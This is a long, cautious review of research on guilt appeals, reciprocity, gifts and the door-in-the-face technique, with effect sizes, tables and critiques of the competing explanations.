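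Turner and Rains tested both ideas in *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), a meta-analysis of 26 comparisons between stronger and weaker appeals. The stronger appeals made people feel guiltier (average r = .29) and angrier (average r = .24), though only eight comparisons included a measure of anger. The effect on attitudes and intentions was small. The amount of guilt a message produced had neither a linear nor a curved relationship with how persuasive it was. Controlling for anger in those eight comparisons did not change this result, nor did measuring guilt differently.

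This is a serious problem for the theory that guilt appeals work by making people feel guilty. If the theory is right, the messages that produced the most guilt should have changed the most minds. There are two reasons not to abandon the theory on this evidence alone. First, twenty-six comparisons are a weak test of a relationship across studies, especially when the studies differ in topic and in how they measure guilt. Second, guilt could predict persuasion within every study but not across them. A leaflet about a child's illness might cause intense guilt but ask for something difficult, while a leaflet about litter might cause mild guilt and ask for something easy. For each leaflet, the readers who feel guiltier could be the ones who comply, even though the illness leaflet persuades fewer people overall.

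Anger, which is part of how people respond when they notice pressure, might explain why stronger appeals gain so little. A stronger appeal can also damage the sender's reputation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a study in which 250 British consumers watched one-minute videos about child hunger and childhood cancer. Some videos used dramatic language and images of starving children, while others focused on children who were beating cancer. Viewers of the harsher videos became suspicious of the advertisers and questioned their commitment to the cause. The videos differed in subject and hopefulness as well as guilt, and the study measured opinions of the advertisers, not donations. A charity may accept some loss of goodwill if the appeal brings in donations.

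### Why the figure for health messages is so high

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions*, Xu and Guo (2018) combined eight studies with 2,061 participants and found an average r of .49, with a confidence interval from .31 to .64. That converts to a d of about 1.1, nearly six times the effect that Peng and colleagues found.

The choice of studies explains the difference better than the choice of outcomes. According to Peng and colleagues, several of the eight studies were not designed to make people feel guilty. One of them varied what people believed about social norms. The result of such a study may be evidence about persuasion, but it should not count as an effect of guilt. Xu and Guo also included only attitudes and intentions, which could explain a small part of the difference, but not much, since Peng and colleagues' averages for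 those two outcomes were 0.14 and 0.29.

Effects as large as .49 (a d of about 1.1) are rare when researchers compare two versions of a leaflet. The figure would also be easier to explain if some of the studies had only correlated guilt with intentions, since people who care about their health may both feel guilty about neglecting it and intend to do better.

Peng and colleagues' average for health messages was lower, at −0.01, but it came from only four effects in two studies. They suggest that it was lower partly because they counted outcomes such as people's confidence that they could act. Neither review's figure is a good estimate of how well guilt works in health campaigns. Both reviews found that guilt appeals had larger effects in text alone than in text with pictures, though in Peng and colleagues' data this advantage was uncertain once they adjusted for other features of the studies.

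### Appeals to morality in general

Guilt appeals are one kind of message about what people ought to do. If guilt is especially influential, they should work better than the other kinds. *Forced to face the truth* (Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 400 studies of moral reminders, which include messages about consequences, messages about norms and prompts to think about morality. The average effect was g = 0.24, slightly above the 0.19 for guilt appeals. The outcomes differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is no sign that adding guilt makes a moral message more effective.

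Moral reminders had a statistically significant backfire effect in 12% of the studies. If reminders never did harm, chance alone would produce such a result in at most 2.5% of studies at the usual significance threshold, so some of these backfires are probably real. Information about consequences was particularly effective. Messages about what other people approve or disapprove of were more likely to backfire, which resembles the finding that blame weakens guilt appeals.

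*The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), by Sylvia Xu, Laetitia Mulder and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of messages that invoke moral obligations. They found a small positive effect on behaviour and no condition in which the effect was negative, according to the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026). Appeals worked better when they stressed what was wrong with not complying, and when they mentioned that most other people comply. Pushy language made them less effective.

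The two reviews are compatible because Frohly and colleagues counted individual studies, while the Groningen researchers averaged results across groups of studies. A group can have a positive average even if the messages backfired in some of its studies. An average can also hide opposite reactions within a single audience. In *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (2026), an appeal to animal welfare increased the intention to buy meat alternatives only among people who were not very attached to meat, and it backfired among others.

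These averages may also be too high. In an experiment by Mazar and colleagues (2008), people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments before a test cheated less than people who recalled ten books, with a d of 0.48. Collins, in *Does a moral reminder decrease cheating?*, describes an attempt by 25 laboratories to repeat the experiment with 5,786 participants. In the main analysis, people who had recalled the commandments instead claimed to have solved slightly more problems than the others. None of the studies in these reviews tested guilt appeals on a similar scale, so their average of 0.19 has not had a comparable check.

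### From message to guilt to behaviour

The effect of a guilt appeal on behaviour is much smaller than the effect of guilt that people already feel. There may be a simple reason. A message has to make people feel guilty before the guilt can make them comply, and it loses some of its force at each step. If guilt is the only route from the message to the behaviour, the overall correlation is the product of the correlations for the two steps:

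r (message and behaviour) = r (message and guilt) × r (guilt and compliance)

Peng and colleagues found an effect on guilt of g = 0.46, or an r of about .22. Boster and colleagues reported an r of .26 for guilt and compliance. Multiplying the two gives a predicted effect on behaviour of about .06. The effect Peng and colleagues actually found was g = 0.16, or an r of about .08. For the charity, an r of .06 would raise agreement from 30% to between 35% and 36%, and an r of .08 would raise it to between 37% and 38%. No study in this literature is large enough to distinguish those two results.

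The agreement depends on several assumptions, the most doubtful being that guilt appeals affect compliance only through guilt. They also give people information and may arouse pity, which could increase compliance, or anger, which could reduce it. Turner and Rains's figures give an r of .29 for guilt and .24 for anger. At these values, the guilt route adds about .08 to the overall correlation. The anger route would cancel this if the correlation between anger and compliance were about -.31, which means anger would have to deter people slightly more than guilt motivates them.

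The calculation also treats two kinds of guilt as the same. Most of the people in Boster and colleagues' review had done something wrong, or believed they had, while most readers of a charity leaflet have not. Guilt about one's own misdeed may be a stronger motive than guilt about other people's poverty. The formula also assumes that a given increase in guilt has the same effect on compliance however guilty a person already feels.

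The .26 probably understates the link between felt guilt and compliance that the formula requires, because it measures the effect of trying to induce guilt, which doesn't work on everyone. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the inductions had a correlation of .50 with felt guilt. The second step would then be .26 / .50, or .52, and the predicted effect on behaviour would be .22 × .52, or about .11. That is higher than the .08 that Peng and colleagues found, so anger could have reduced the effect. Nobody knows the actual correlation, because few of the early researchers measured guilt.

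So the match between .06 and .08 is weak evidence that guilt appeals work through guilt, because moral reminders have a similar average effect and many of them don't try to induce guilt. The calculation is more useful for showing why we should expect a small effect even if the theory is right. People who imagined breaking their mother's foot felt guiltier than those who imagined breaking their own, with a d of about 1.0, or an r of .45. Suppose a charity's message increased readers' guilt by that much, which is twice what the average guilt appeal achieves. If we use .26 for the second step, agreement would rise from 30% to about 41%, and most readers would still refuse.

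## Favours and the obligation to return them

A charity can send people a free pen or a sheet of address labels before asking for a donation. It then relies on the norm of reciprocity instead of trying to make them feel guilty by accusing them of something.

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner gave the standard account in *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960). He argued that the norm requires people to help, and not to injure, those who have helped them. He distinguished this moral rule from the practice of trading benefits, which people may do without any sense of duty, and from the folk belief that favours are eventually returned. He suggested that the norm is part of every society's moral code, but that it can't fully apply to people who may be unable to repay, such as children.

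Someone who receives a favour owes something in return, but its kind and size are not fixed. When a friend turns up to carry boxes, for example, the person moving house has not agreed to a price, as they would have with hired movers. This helps people who do favours in order to get something back, because they can choose what to ask for and when.

The norm of reciprocity applies whether or not the receiver is grateful. Gouldner's second rule, that people should not injure those who have helped them, links the norm to guilt. If refusing a benefactor counts as injuring them, someone considering a refusal has reason to expect guilt.

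It is hard to say whether an unsolicited gift creates an obligation. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that nobody can create a duty to pay by giving people benefits they did not ask for. Most readers would probably agree that they owe nothing for a free pen, and the experiments test whether people behave that way.

### The soft drink and the raffle tickets

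In the best-known experiment, Dennis Regan (1971) paired each participant with an accomplice who posed as another student. The accomplice gave some participants a soft drink they had not asked for. Later he asked all the participants to buy raffle tickets at 25 cents each. He said his old high school wanted to build a gym and he would win $50 if he sold the most tickets. Students who had received a drink bought twice as many tickets as those who had not, according to The Copywriter Club's *P2 2-3 Reciprocity*, a guide for marketers.

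Regan tested whether the drink worked simply by making students like the accomplice. He led some students to like the accomplice and others to dislike him, and he measured how much they liked him. Liking did not explain the effect of the drink, so Regan concluded that obligation did. Goei (2003), in *The Path from Favors to Compliance*, objects that this conclusion follows only if there are no other possible explanations. Regan did not measure obligation, and gratitude or a good mood could also explain whatever liking did not.

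Favours had smaller effects in some later experiments. Goei's *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance* compares Regan's result with those of Boster, Rodriguez and colleagues (1995) and Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999), and with a new experiment using raffle tickets. The last column of the table shows what each effect would mean for the charity in the earlier example, whose plain request persuades 30% of people.

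| Experiment | Participants | r (confidence interval) | Charity's agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boster, Rodriguez and colleagues | 32 | .46 (.18 to .73) | 76% |
| Regan | 77 | .43 (.24 to .60) | 73% |
| Goei | 153 | .24 (.09 to .39) | 54% |
| Whatley and colleagues | 150 | .19 (.04 to .34) | 49% |

The two larger experiments found effects about half the size of those in the two smaller ones. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance or to publication bias. The average effect, weighted by the number of participants, is about .27, almost the same as the .26 that Boster and colleagues found for induced guilt. Four experiments are too few for a reliable average, but these give no sign that a small favour increases compliance more than guilt does.

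### Obligation, gratitude or liking

Goei's own experiments cast doubt on the idea that people return favours because they feel indebted. In the first, students worked on a brainstorming task, and a partner brought some of them a soft drink. When a student said thank you, the partner gave one of three replies: "You're welcome", an assurance that the student didn't need to return the favour, or "Yep, you owe me one." Sixty-two students then rated their feelings on seven-point scales.

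Gratitude averaged 4.5 among students who got no drink and about 6.6 among those who got one, whatever the partner said. Obligation averaged 3.9 without a drink and 3.3 with a drink and a plain "You're welcome". It was higher when the partner mentioned repayment, at 4.7 for "you owe me one" and 4.4 for the assurance that no repayment was necessary, though neither average was far above the middle of the scale. Telling people that they owe nothing may remind them that a favour can create an obligation.

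The second experiment added a request. Students needed an exam booklet, and their partner gave some of them a spare one, either from a backpack or by running to a car about 200 yards away. Afterwards the partner offered to sell them $1 raffle tickets. Students who had received a booklet agreed to buy 1.25 tickets on average, compared with 0.68 for the others. Among those who received one, the more grateful students bought more tickets (r = .27), but how obligated they felt was unrelated to how many they bought (r = .02).

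Goei concludes that gratitude explains the effect of favours better than obligation does. However, students who report a lot of gratitude may be more agreeable people who would have bought more tickets anyway. The run to the car could have settled this, because it made students more grateful without making them feel more obligated. They did not buy more tickets, but from Goei's figures we would expect an effect on compliance of only about r = .09, which an experiment with about 100 students would probably miss.

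Questionnaires might also miss obligation. People may not like to admit that they bought a ticket because they felt they had to. Goei suggests that saying thank you may itself be a form of repayment, which would reduce the feeling of debt before researchers measured it. People can also follow a norm without feeling much pressure, as they do when they join the back of a queue.

Liking may also explain why people comply after receiving a favour. Goei, Lindsey and colleagues (2003), in *The Mediating Roles of Liking and Obligation*, compared this explanation with obligation in a study of 73 women and found more support for liking. Shaw (2008), in *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance*, then tried to vary the two separately. In the first of three experiments, an accomplice showed each participant to a room and asked for help shelving books later. At the door, the accomplice bumped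 into somebody and apologised warmly, swore at them or said nothing. The odds that participants came back to help were 4.5 times higher after the apology than after silence.

Swearing did not reduce helping, perhaps because some students found it funny. But in Shaw's third experiment, which combined the two factors, obligation had no effect on people who disliked the person who had done the favour. This contradicts the usual reading of Regan, that people repay even those they dislike. Shaw recorded whether people came back to help, which is better evidence than a promise to buy tickets. However, the first experiment had only 20 people in each group.

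The evidence that favours increase compliance is much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation. The explanation may not matter to someone deciding whether to accept a free drink, but it matters more for predicting which favours will work. If favours work mainly through gratitude and liking, reminding people of what they owe could weaken the effect, since it may make the favour seem calculated.

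### Repaying when nobody will know

People might return favours because they have internalised the norm, or because they don't want others to think them ungrateful. Whatley and colleagues tested this with 166 undergraduates. Some received a small favour and others did not, and all of them could then comply with a request from the person who did the favour. Some expected this person to find out whether they had complied, while others expected their response to stay private.

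According to the blog *Behaviour Change* (2014), the favour increased compliance both in public and in private, although people were more likely to pledge in public. An audience makes people more helpful anyway, so that difference doesn't necessarily mean they wanted others to see them repaying a debt. To show that, the favour would have to increase compliance more in public than in private.

Burger, Sanchez and colleagues (2009) also found that people returned a favour when the person who had done it was absent. Together these experiments make it unlikely that reputation is the whole explanation. They don't prove that people have internalised the norm, since a grateful person would also repay in private.

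The effect of a favour also fades. Burger, Horita and colleagues (1997) found that a gift increased compliance with a request made soon afterwards, but not with one made much later. This makes more sense if the gift produces a feeling that wears off, such as gratitude, than if people keep a mental account of what they owe, because an ordinary debt doesn't shrink with time.

### Gifts from charities and employers

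The laboratory favours cost very little to give or repay. In *Gift Exchange in the Field*, Falk (2007) tested gifts in a real fundraising appeal. Before Christmas 2001, a charity sent nearly 10,000 letters to people in and around Zurich, asking for money for schools for street children in Dhaka. A random third of the letters contained one postcard with an envelope, another third contained four, and the rest contained none. The cards showed children's paintings, and the letter described them as a gift from the children of Dhaka. An earlier version of the paper, *Charitable Giving as a Gift Exchange* (Falk, 2004), reports the amounts in Swiss francs (CHF).

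| | No gift | One postcard | Four postcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 3,262 | 3,237 | 3,347 |
| Recipients who donated | 12% | 14% | 21% |
| Raised per letter | CHF 7.56 | CHF 8.37 | CHF 12.21 |
| Recipients who donated to the next appeal | 9.6% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

Falk reports that a gift of four postcards increased the number of donations by 75%, a figure based on rounded percentages. The raw counts give about 70%. The effect size (r) is only about .11, well below the laboratory results, but the gift was still very profitable. Each set of cards cost about CHF 0.50 and brought in an extra CHF 4.65. The extra income excludes donations above CHF 500, because a single donation of CHF 20,000 would have distorted the comparison.

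People who had received cards were slightly less likely to give to the charity's next appeal, in February, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Over both appeals, letters with four cards still raised CHF 4.28 more than letters without any.

It is less clear that people donated to repay the gift. A card might make people notice the letter, but Falk argues that four cards would hardly attract more attention than one. However, four paintings by poor children may also arouse more sympathy than one. The sizes of the donations fit repayment better. Among people who received four cards, 79% of donations were CHF 60 or less, compared with 72% among people who received none. Some of the extra donors may have given just enough to feel that they had paid for the cards.

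Gifts are not always so profitable. Falk's charity wrote to a list of people with a high response rate, and Falk suspects that gifts might stop working once donors expect them. Alpizar and colleagues (2008) gave visitors to a national park in Costa Rica a small gift before asking for a contribution. More of them contributed, but those who did gave less, so the gift raised little extra money.

Gneezy and List (2006) hired people to enter data for a university library and paid some of them more than they had promised. These workers were more productive for the first few hours, and then no more productive than the others. The library would have got more data entered for the same budget by paying everyone the promised wage. The same thing happened with door-to-door fundraisers. Falk's donors could return the charity's favour with a single donation, but these workers would have had to keep up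 the extra effort for as long as the job lasted.

### Gifts at someone else's expense

Donors repay a charity with their own money, but a doctor who accepts lunch from a drug company can repay it by prescribing the company's drug, which costs the doctor nothing. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) studied this kind of repayment with students in Munich.

Each decision maker received a fixed wage of 20 tokens to choose between two products for a client, who was another student. The products were lotteries, each with two equally likely payoffs, and the client received the winnings. The producer of the chosen lottery earned 16 tokens and the other producer earned nothing. In each round, one of the producers could give the decision maker two tokens, but had to decide before seeing the lotteries, so the gift could not signal quality. Neither the client nor the producers found out which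 lottery the decision maker had chosen, and everyone had new partners in the next round, so decision makers had nothing to gain by favouring a producer who had given them tokens.

When gifts were impossible, decision makers chose this producer's lottery 34% of the time. This rose to 68% after a gift and fell to 21% when the producer could have given one but did not. Even when the lottery's average payoff was six tokens lower than the alternative's, decision makers who had received a gift chose it 49% of the time. They were far less willing to repay a gift with their own money. In a version where they had no client and kept the winnings themselves, they still favoured producers who gave them something, but fewer than 5% chose the lottery when it was six tokens worse.

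Almost all the decision makers agreed that the producer had given the gift to influence them, and 62.5% admitted that it had worked. Of those who admitted it, two-thirds liked the producer better and just over half thought the producer deserved the sale, but only a fifth felt obliged to buy. This is similar to Goei's finding that favours produce more goodwill than felt debt. The results also suggest that recognising a tactic is not enough to resist it, at least when giving in costs the person nothing.

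Common safeguards did not help much. Decision makers behaved much the same when clients could see the gift and the choice. Limiting the size of gifts might even be counterproductive, because decision makers favoured the producer only 50% of the time when the gift was three times as large, compared with 68% for the smaller gift. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that decision makers expected producers to pass on the larger gift, since it would benefit them so much, and gave them less credit for doing so. Surprise might also explain why four postcards worked better than one in Zurich, where donors were presumably not expecting any. Paying decision makers a share of the client's winnings reduced the bias, but clients offered this only 30% of the time. When clients could have offered a share but did not, the bias grew. The published version of the study involved 740 students, according to the American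 Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017).

### When gifts fail

The Munich decision makers could not refuse the gift. Outside the laboratory, people who suspect a bribe can hand it back, and the people Gao and colleagues surveyed tended to turn down help when they felt obligation or guilt. So the experiment is better evidence about people who have already accepted a gift than about how many would accept one.

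A gift can also make people less helpful if it interferes with something they want to be free to do. In an experiment by Brehm and Cole (1966), participants expected to rate another student, who brought some of them a soft drink and later needed help with a chore. The drink made participants more helpful when the rating seemed unimportant, but less helpful when it seemed important and they had reason to want to stay impartial. Brehm and Cole attributed this to reactance.

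The decision makers in Munich were supposed to choose for a client, so they also had a reason to stay impartial, yet they favoured the producer who gave them something. The difference may be that only a few of a stranger's tokens were at stake. People might protect their independence more when a judgement is important.

The effect of a favour also depends on the request. Boster, Fediuk and Kotowski (2001) found that a favour did not increase compliance with an antisocial request. In Malmendier and Schmidt's study, decision makers did harm their clients after receiving a gift, but they did so without being asked. An explicit request to cheat someone would have made the harm harder to ignore.

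The relationship between the two people also matters. Goei reports that Boster, Rodriguez and colleagues found support for the obligation explanation among strangers but not among friends. Friends often help each other without a favour to prompt them, and may not keep track of small debts. The norm also seems to be weaker at work. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) describes five studies in which Peter Belmi and Jeffrey Pfeffer found that people felt less obligated to return a favour in an organisation than in personal life, and were more likely to think about what they would gain by returning it.

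Finally, a gift can be too large to repay. Greenberg and Shapiro (1971) found that people were less willing to ask for help when they did not expect to be able to return it. People who receive such help may feel indebted and have no way to relieve the feeling except by avoiding the helper. A small request from the helper can then be welcome because it gives them a way to repay. If the helper never asks for anything, they may stay away.

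Letting people return an unsolicited gift makes it less of an imposition. In *Returnable Reciprocity*, Zlatev and Rogers ran four studies with 3,788 people, including a large field experiment in which they asked people to complete a survey. People were more likely to comply when they could return the gift. This is surprising if the pressure to comply comes from an obligation people can't escape. Perhaps people who keep a gift they could have returned have, in a sense, accepted it, and can no longer tell themselves that they never chose to owe anything.

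## Door-in-the-face: asking for too much, then for less

A person can create a sense of obligation without giving anything away. If they ask for far more than they want, are refused, and then ask for less, they appear to have made a concession, even if they never expected to get the larger request. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, because people figuratively slam the door on the first request. The smaller request, which the asker wanted all along, is the target request.

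The woman who is moving house could use the technique on her brother by asking him to take a whole week off work. When he says he can't, she asks for just Saturday. He might agree because he feels he should meet her halfway, because he feels guilty about turning her down, or because a day seems short compared with a week. Psychologists have argued for fifty years about which of these reasons matters most.

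### The zoo trip

*Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975) introduced the technique in three experiments. In the first, the experimenters approached 72 students on Arizona State University's campus. They asked some of the students to volunteer with young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years, and all of these students refused. The experimenters then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 50% agreed.

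Only 17% agreed when the zoo trip was the sole request, so the effect size (r) is about .35. To test whether hearing about a two-year commitment is enough to make a two-hour trip seem easy, a third group heard about both and could volunteer for either. In that group, 25% chose the zoo, so hearing about the larger commitment is apparently not enough, and refusing it seems to matter too. But each group had only 24 students, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 50% and 25% about one time in 14.

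In the second experiment, the technique did not work when one person made the large request and a different person made the small one. This counts against the idea that refusing makes people more helpful in general, because those who refused should have helped whoever asked next.

The third experiment tested whether people simply give in to someone who keeps asking. Some students heard a different small request before they were asked to go on the zoo trip, and 33% of them agreed to go, the same rate as among students who were asked only about the zoo. Among students who had first refused the two-year commitment, 54% agreed.

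The effect size in the third experiment is about .21, well below the .35 in the first. The technique worked about as well both times, with 50% and 54% agreeing, but agreement to the same request in the control group rose from 17% to 33%. Groups of 24 can easily differ that much by chance, so .35 is probably too high.

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, repeated the third experiment with 410 people, mostly women, at the University of Cologne. After refusing the two-year commitment, 51% agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 38% of people who heard only the small request and 30% of those who first heard another small one. The effect is about .17 against the two control groups together, which averaged about 34%, and about .13 against the small request alone. Both are somewhat lower than the original .21, but the pattern is the same.

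The researchers excluded people who accepted the two-year commitment. That probably makes the effect look slightly smaller than it is, because equally willing people stayed in the control groups.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Genschow says the results support the idea that the technique relies on reciprocity. The results are evidence against persistence alone as the explanation, but people who felt guilty about refusing would have behaved the same way.

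### The average effect on promises and on behaviour

Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found an average r of .15 in an early meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), and called the effect small even under the best conditions. An effect of that size would raise agreement from 30% to between 44% and 45% for the charity in the earlier example. Two later meta-analyses, one by Thomas Feeley and colleagues (2012) and the *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), separated agreeing to the request from carrying it out.

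| | 2012 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on saying yes (r) | .126 (78 comparisons) | .14 (89 comparisons) |
| Charity's rate, starting from 30% | 42% | 43% to 44% |
| Effect on carrying it out (r) | .052 (39 comparisons) | .08 (53 comparisons) |
| Charity's rate, starting from 30% | 35% | 37% to 38% |

The average effect of .052 on behaviour was not statistically significant. The University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012) reported that the technique may get people to promise a donation but is not effective in getting them to make it. That claim was too strong even then, because a non-significant average is not necessarily zero. The 2025 average of .08 is significant, though close to the earlier one. The effect on behaviour has grown over the years, while the effect on saying yes has not changed.

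The technique still seems to affect promises more than behaviour, although the two averages come partly from different experiments. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, followed the same people from promise to act. They telephoned students about volunteering at a mental health agency and gave those who agreed an appointment with the programme's coordinator. Eleven of the 13 who agreed after refusing a two-year commitment kept the appointment, compared with three of the six who agreed after hearing only the small request. These numbers are tiny, but they don't suggest that the technique makes people less likely to keep their promises.

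An r of .14 is about half the .26 that Boster and colleagues found for guilt that people already feel. The .08 for behaviour is about the same as the effect of guilt appeals on behaviour. The Cologne replication somewhat eases the concern about publication bias, because the effect it found compared with making the small request alone (.13) is almost identical to the average for saying yes.

### When it works

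The technique generally needs a cause that helps other people, as Dillard and colleagues concluded. Millar (2001) found that it becomes less effective when it serves someone's personal interests. A shopper who refuses an expensive sofa hasn't let anyone down, and so has no reason to make up for it by buying a cushion. There are exceptions, however, such as when Ebster and Neumayr (2008) used the technique to sell home-made cheese.

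The second request also has to come soon after the first. Cann, Sherman and Elkes (1975) telephoned people on behalf of a road safety organisation and asked them to spend two hours counting cars. Most refused. The callers then asked them to give 15 brochures to people they knew. Nearly 90% agreed if this request came immediately, compared with 62% of people who were asked only to give out the brochures. When the callers waited seven to ten days, 50% agreed, which was not significantly different from the 62%. Feeley and colleagues also found no benefit after a delay of more than a day.

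The same person should make both requests, as in Cialdini's second experiment. This condition has the best support from the meta-analyses. Feeley and colleagues found a significant difference between experiments with one requester and those with two. They also found reliable effects for prosocial causes, for requests made without a delay and for pairs of requests that would benefit the same people. But experiments with these features did not differ significantly from those without them, so reviewers cannot be sure that the features matter.

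Both later meta-analyses found that the technique works better when few people would agree to the small request alone. This is as expected, since it cannot add much to a request that most people accept anyway. But part of the pattern may be an artefact, even apart from the way a low baseline inflates r. Researchers measure the effect against a control group, so if unusually few people in that group happen to agree, the baseline looks low and the effect looks large. Cialdini's first and third experiments differed in this way. A low baseline is not essential, since the technique also worked well in the brochure experiment, where 62% of the control group agreed.

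Feeley and colleagues found that the technique was better at getting people to agree to volunteer or take part in research than to agree to give money. But the 50-year review reports that requests for money did better than requests to volunteer when studies measured what people actually did. Perhaps people promise their time more readily but follow through more often with money because they can hand it over before the feeling fades.

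### When it backfires

Some people are less likely to comply with a small request if they hear a large one first. Hayes, Dwyer and colleagues (1984) tried the technique in requests for blood donation. Feeley and colleagues calculated an effect of −.16 from the results for 607 people, some of whom were current or past donors. Even-Chen, Yinon and Bizman (1978) found that a first request that is only moderately large can also reduce compliance.

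The technique can also backfire when the request seems wrong. Magdalena Paska (2002) asked drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition to remove parking spaces for disabled people. Of the drivers asked only to sign, 37.5% agreed. Paska first asked other drivers to collect signatures, which they all refused to do, and only 12.5% of them then signed. Paska found the same pattern when students were asked to sign a petition against public funding for homeless people. A third signed when asked only to sign, but none did after refusing to join a protest on the issue. Refusing the first request may have given people time to notice what they objected to.

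A third kind of backfire depends on how people think about themselves. UT Austin News' *Popular 'Door-in-the-Face' Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* describes research from 2013 by Marlone Henderson and colleagues at the University of Texas. The researchers encouraged some participants to think abstractly by asking about their broad goals in life rather than the specific steps they take to do things. In a preliminary experiment, participants who thought more abstractly rated themselves as more selfish after refusing to organise a blood drive, but not if nobody had asked them to organise one.

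Henderson's team then ran three experiments with 710 participants. About half heard an extreme request before a small one, such as a request for $10, and the others heard only the small request. After refusing the extreme request, abstract thinkers were less likely than concrete thinkers to agree to the small one. Among concrete thinkers, the technique worked no better than making the small request alone.

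Henderson argues that abstract thinkers treat a refusal as evidence about their character, decide that they are not generous, and then refuse other requests. This is closer to shame than to guilt. A $10 donation can make up for one refusal, but it may do little to change how someone sees their own character. However, the selfishness ratings came from a separate experiment, so they don't establish that feeling selfish caused the refusals. Most people in both groups also agreed to the small request when it wasn't preceded by a larger one, so the technique had little room to increase compliance.

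### Five explanations and what they predict

Cialdini and colleagues explain the technique by reciprocal concessions. They argue that people see the smaller request as a concession and that the norm of reciprocity obliges them to make one in return. Since they can only say yes or no, they concede by saying yes. O'Keefe and Figgé (1997) argue instead that refusing to help a good cause makes people feel guilty, and that the second request gives them a way to relieve that guilt.

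Pendleton and Batson (1979) suggest that people worry about how refusing the large request makes them look. On this self-presentation account, they agree to the small request to show that they are not uncaring. On the social responsibility account, refusing reminds people that, by their own standards, they ought to help those in need. Finally, perceptual contrast is the tendency for something to seem smaller next to something large, as a day does next to a week.

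The accounts predict different effects when the requester, the beneficiary or the size of the first request changes. Researchers did not always state these predictions explicitly, so some entries below are inferences.

| Explanation | Someone else makes the small request | The small request helps a different beneficiary | The first request is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal concessions | No effect, because this person has conceded nothing | Still works, because the asker has settled for less | Larger effect |
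| Guilt | Still works if any good deed relieves guilt, but not if people want to make amends to the person they refused | Weaker if people feel guilty towards the original beneficiary | No clear prediction |
| Self-presentation | No effect unless this person saw the refusal | Still works | Smaller effect, because the refusal is easier to excuse |
| Social responsibility | Still works | Still works for anyone in need | No clear prediction |
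| Perceptual contrast | Still works | Still works | Larger effect |
| Evidence | No effect | Unclear | Larger effect in recent analyses, no difference in older ones |

### Concessions or contrast

Two earlier reviews, Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986) and O'Keefe and Hale (1998), found no relationship between the size of the concession and the size of the effect, which is evidence against the reciprocal concessions theory. One could reply that any concession creates the same obligation, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

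More recent analyses of past experiments found that larger concessions did go with larger effects. In 25 comparisons, researchers could calculate the percentage by which the second request was smaller than the first, and this correlated with the effect at r = .35. In another 12 comparisons, they used students' ratings of the concession, and the correlation was .55. A further nine comparisons gave a correlation of .68. These correlations measure how closely the size of the concession tracked the size of the effect, not how large the effect was.

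With so few comparisons, each correlation is imprecise. The true value of the .35 correlation, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about .65. The researchers also adjusted for measurement error in the correlations based on ratings, which makes those correlations larger. Still, all three correlations are in the same direction, so there probably is some relationship.

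This finding counts against the self-presentation account, because people can more easily excuse themselves for refusing an enormous request. It does not distinguish between the concessions and contrast accounts, because a larger first request makes the asker appear to give up more and also makes the second request seem smaller.

Miller and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. They divided a concession into what the asker gives up and what the other person saves. One group of students heard the usual sequence, a request for two years of volunteering followed by a request for a single two-hour session. Two other groups heard a pair of two-hour requests, one for counselling and one for office work, in varying order. The caller told one of these groups that the second job would benefit the caller less, and told the other that it would be easier for the student. A control group heard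 only one two-hour request.

| What the second request involved | Agreed | Kept the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Less work, and a sacrifice by the caller | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| Easier work only | 78.9% | 57.9% |
| A sacrifice by the caller only | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Control | 28.6% | 14.3% |

Easier work made a large difference, while the caller's sacrifice made a small one that was not statistically significant. Miller and colleagues conclude that contrast explains the technique better than reciprocity does. But the sacrifice was very slight, since the caller told students only that the job was "not as advantageous to me to fill". The caller also did not tell the control group that the work was easy, so people may have agreed because they believed this description, whether or not they had just refused something else.

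Contrast also does not easily explain Cialdini's experiments, in which hearing about the larger commitment did not increase compliance much and the effect disappeared when a different person made the second request. Miller and colleagues reply that people may have to consider and refuse the large request before it becomes their standard for comparison, and that they may compare only requests that seem related. They add that people may feel relieved when the second request is modest. These points are reasonable, but they make contrast harder to distinguish from the other explanations, because it now also depends on a refusal, an emotion and a connection between the requests.

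Abrahams and Bell (1994) varied the size of the first request. An accomplice in a waiting room asked people to spend either 30 or 10 hours helping to organise a march in support of people with AIDS. When they refused, the accomplice asked them to sponsor the march instead. About 66% agreed, compared with 26% of people who heard only the sponsorship request. The size of the first request made no difference, which counts against the contrast explanation. It is also hard to explain by reciprocal concessions, since giving up a request for 30 hours looks like a bigger concession than giving up one for 10. Emphasising the concession made a difference only in certain conditions.

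### Guilt at refusing

The guilt explanation fits two of the conditions better than reciprocity does. Refusing a charity seems more likely to cause guilt than refusing a salesperson, which would explain why the cause matters. Guilt also fades, which would explain why a delay matters, whereas people often return favours long after receiving them. However, Burger and colleagues found that the effect of a gift on compliance also fades, which weakens the second point.

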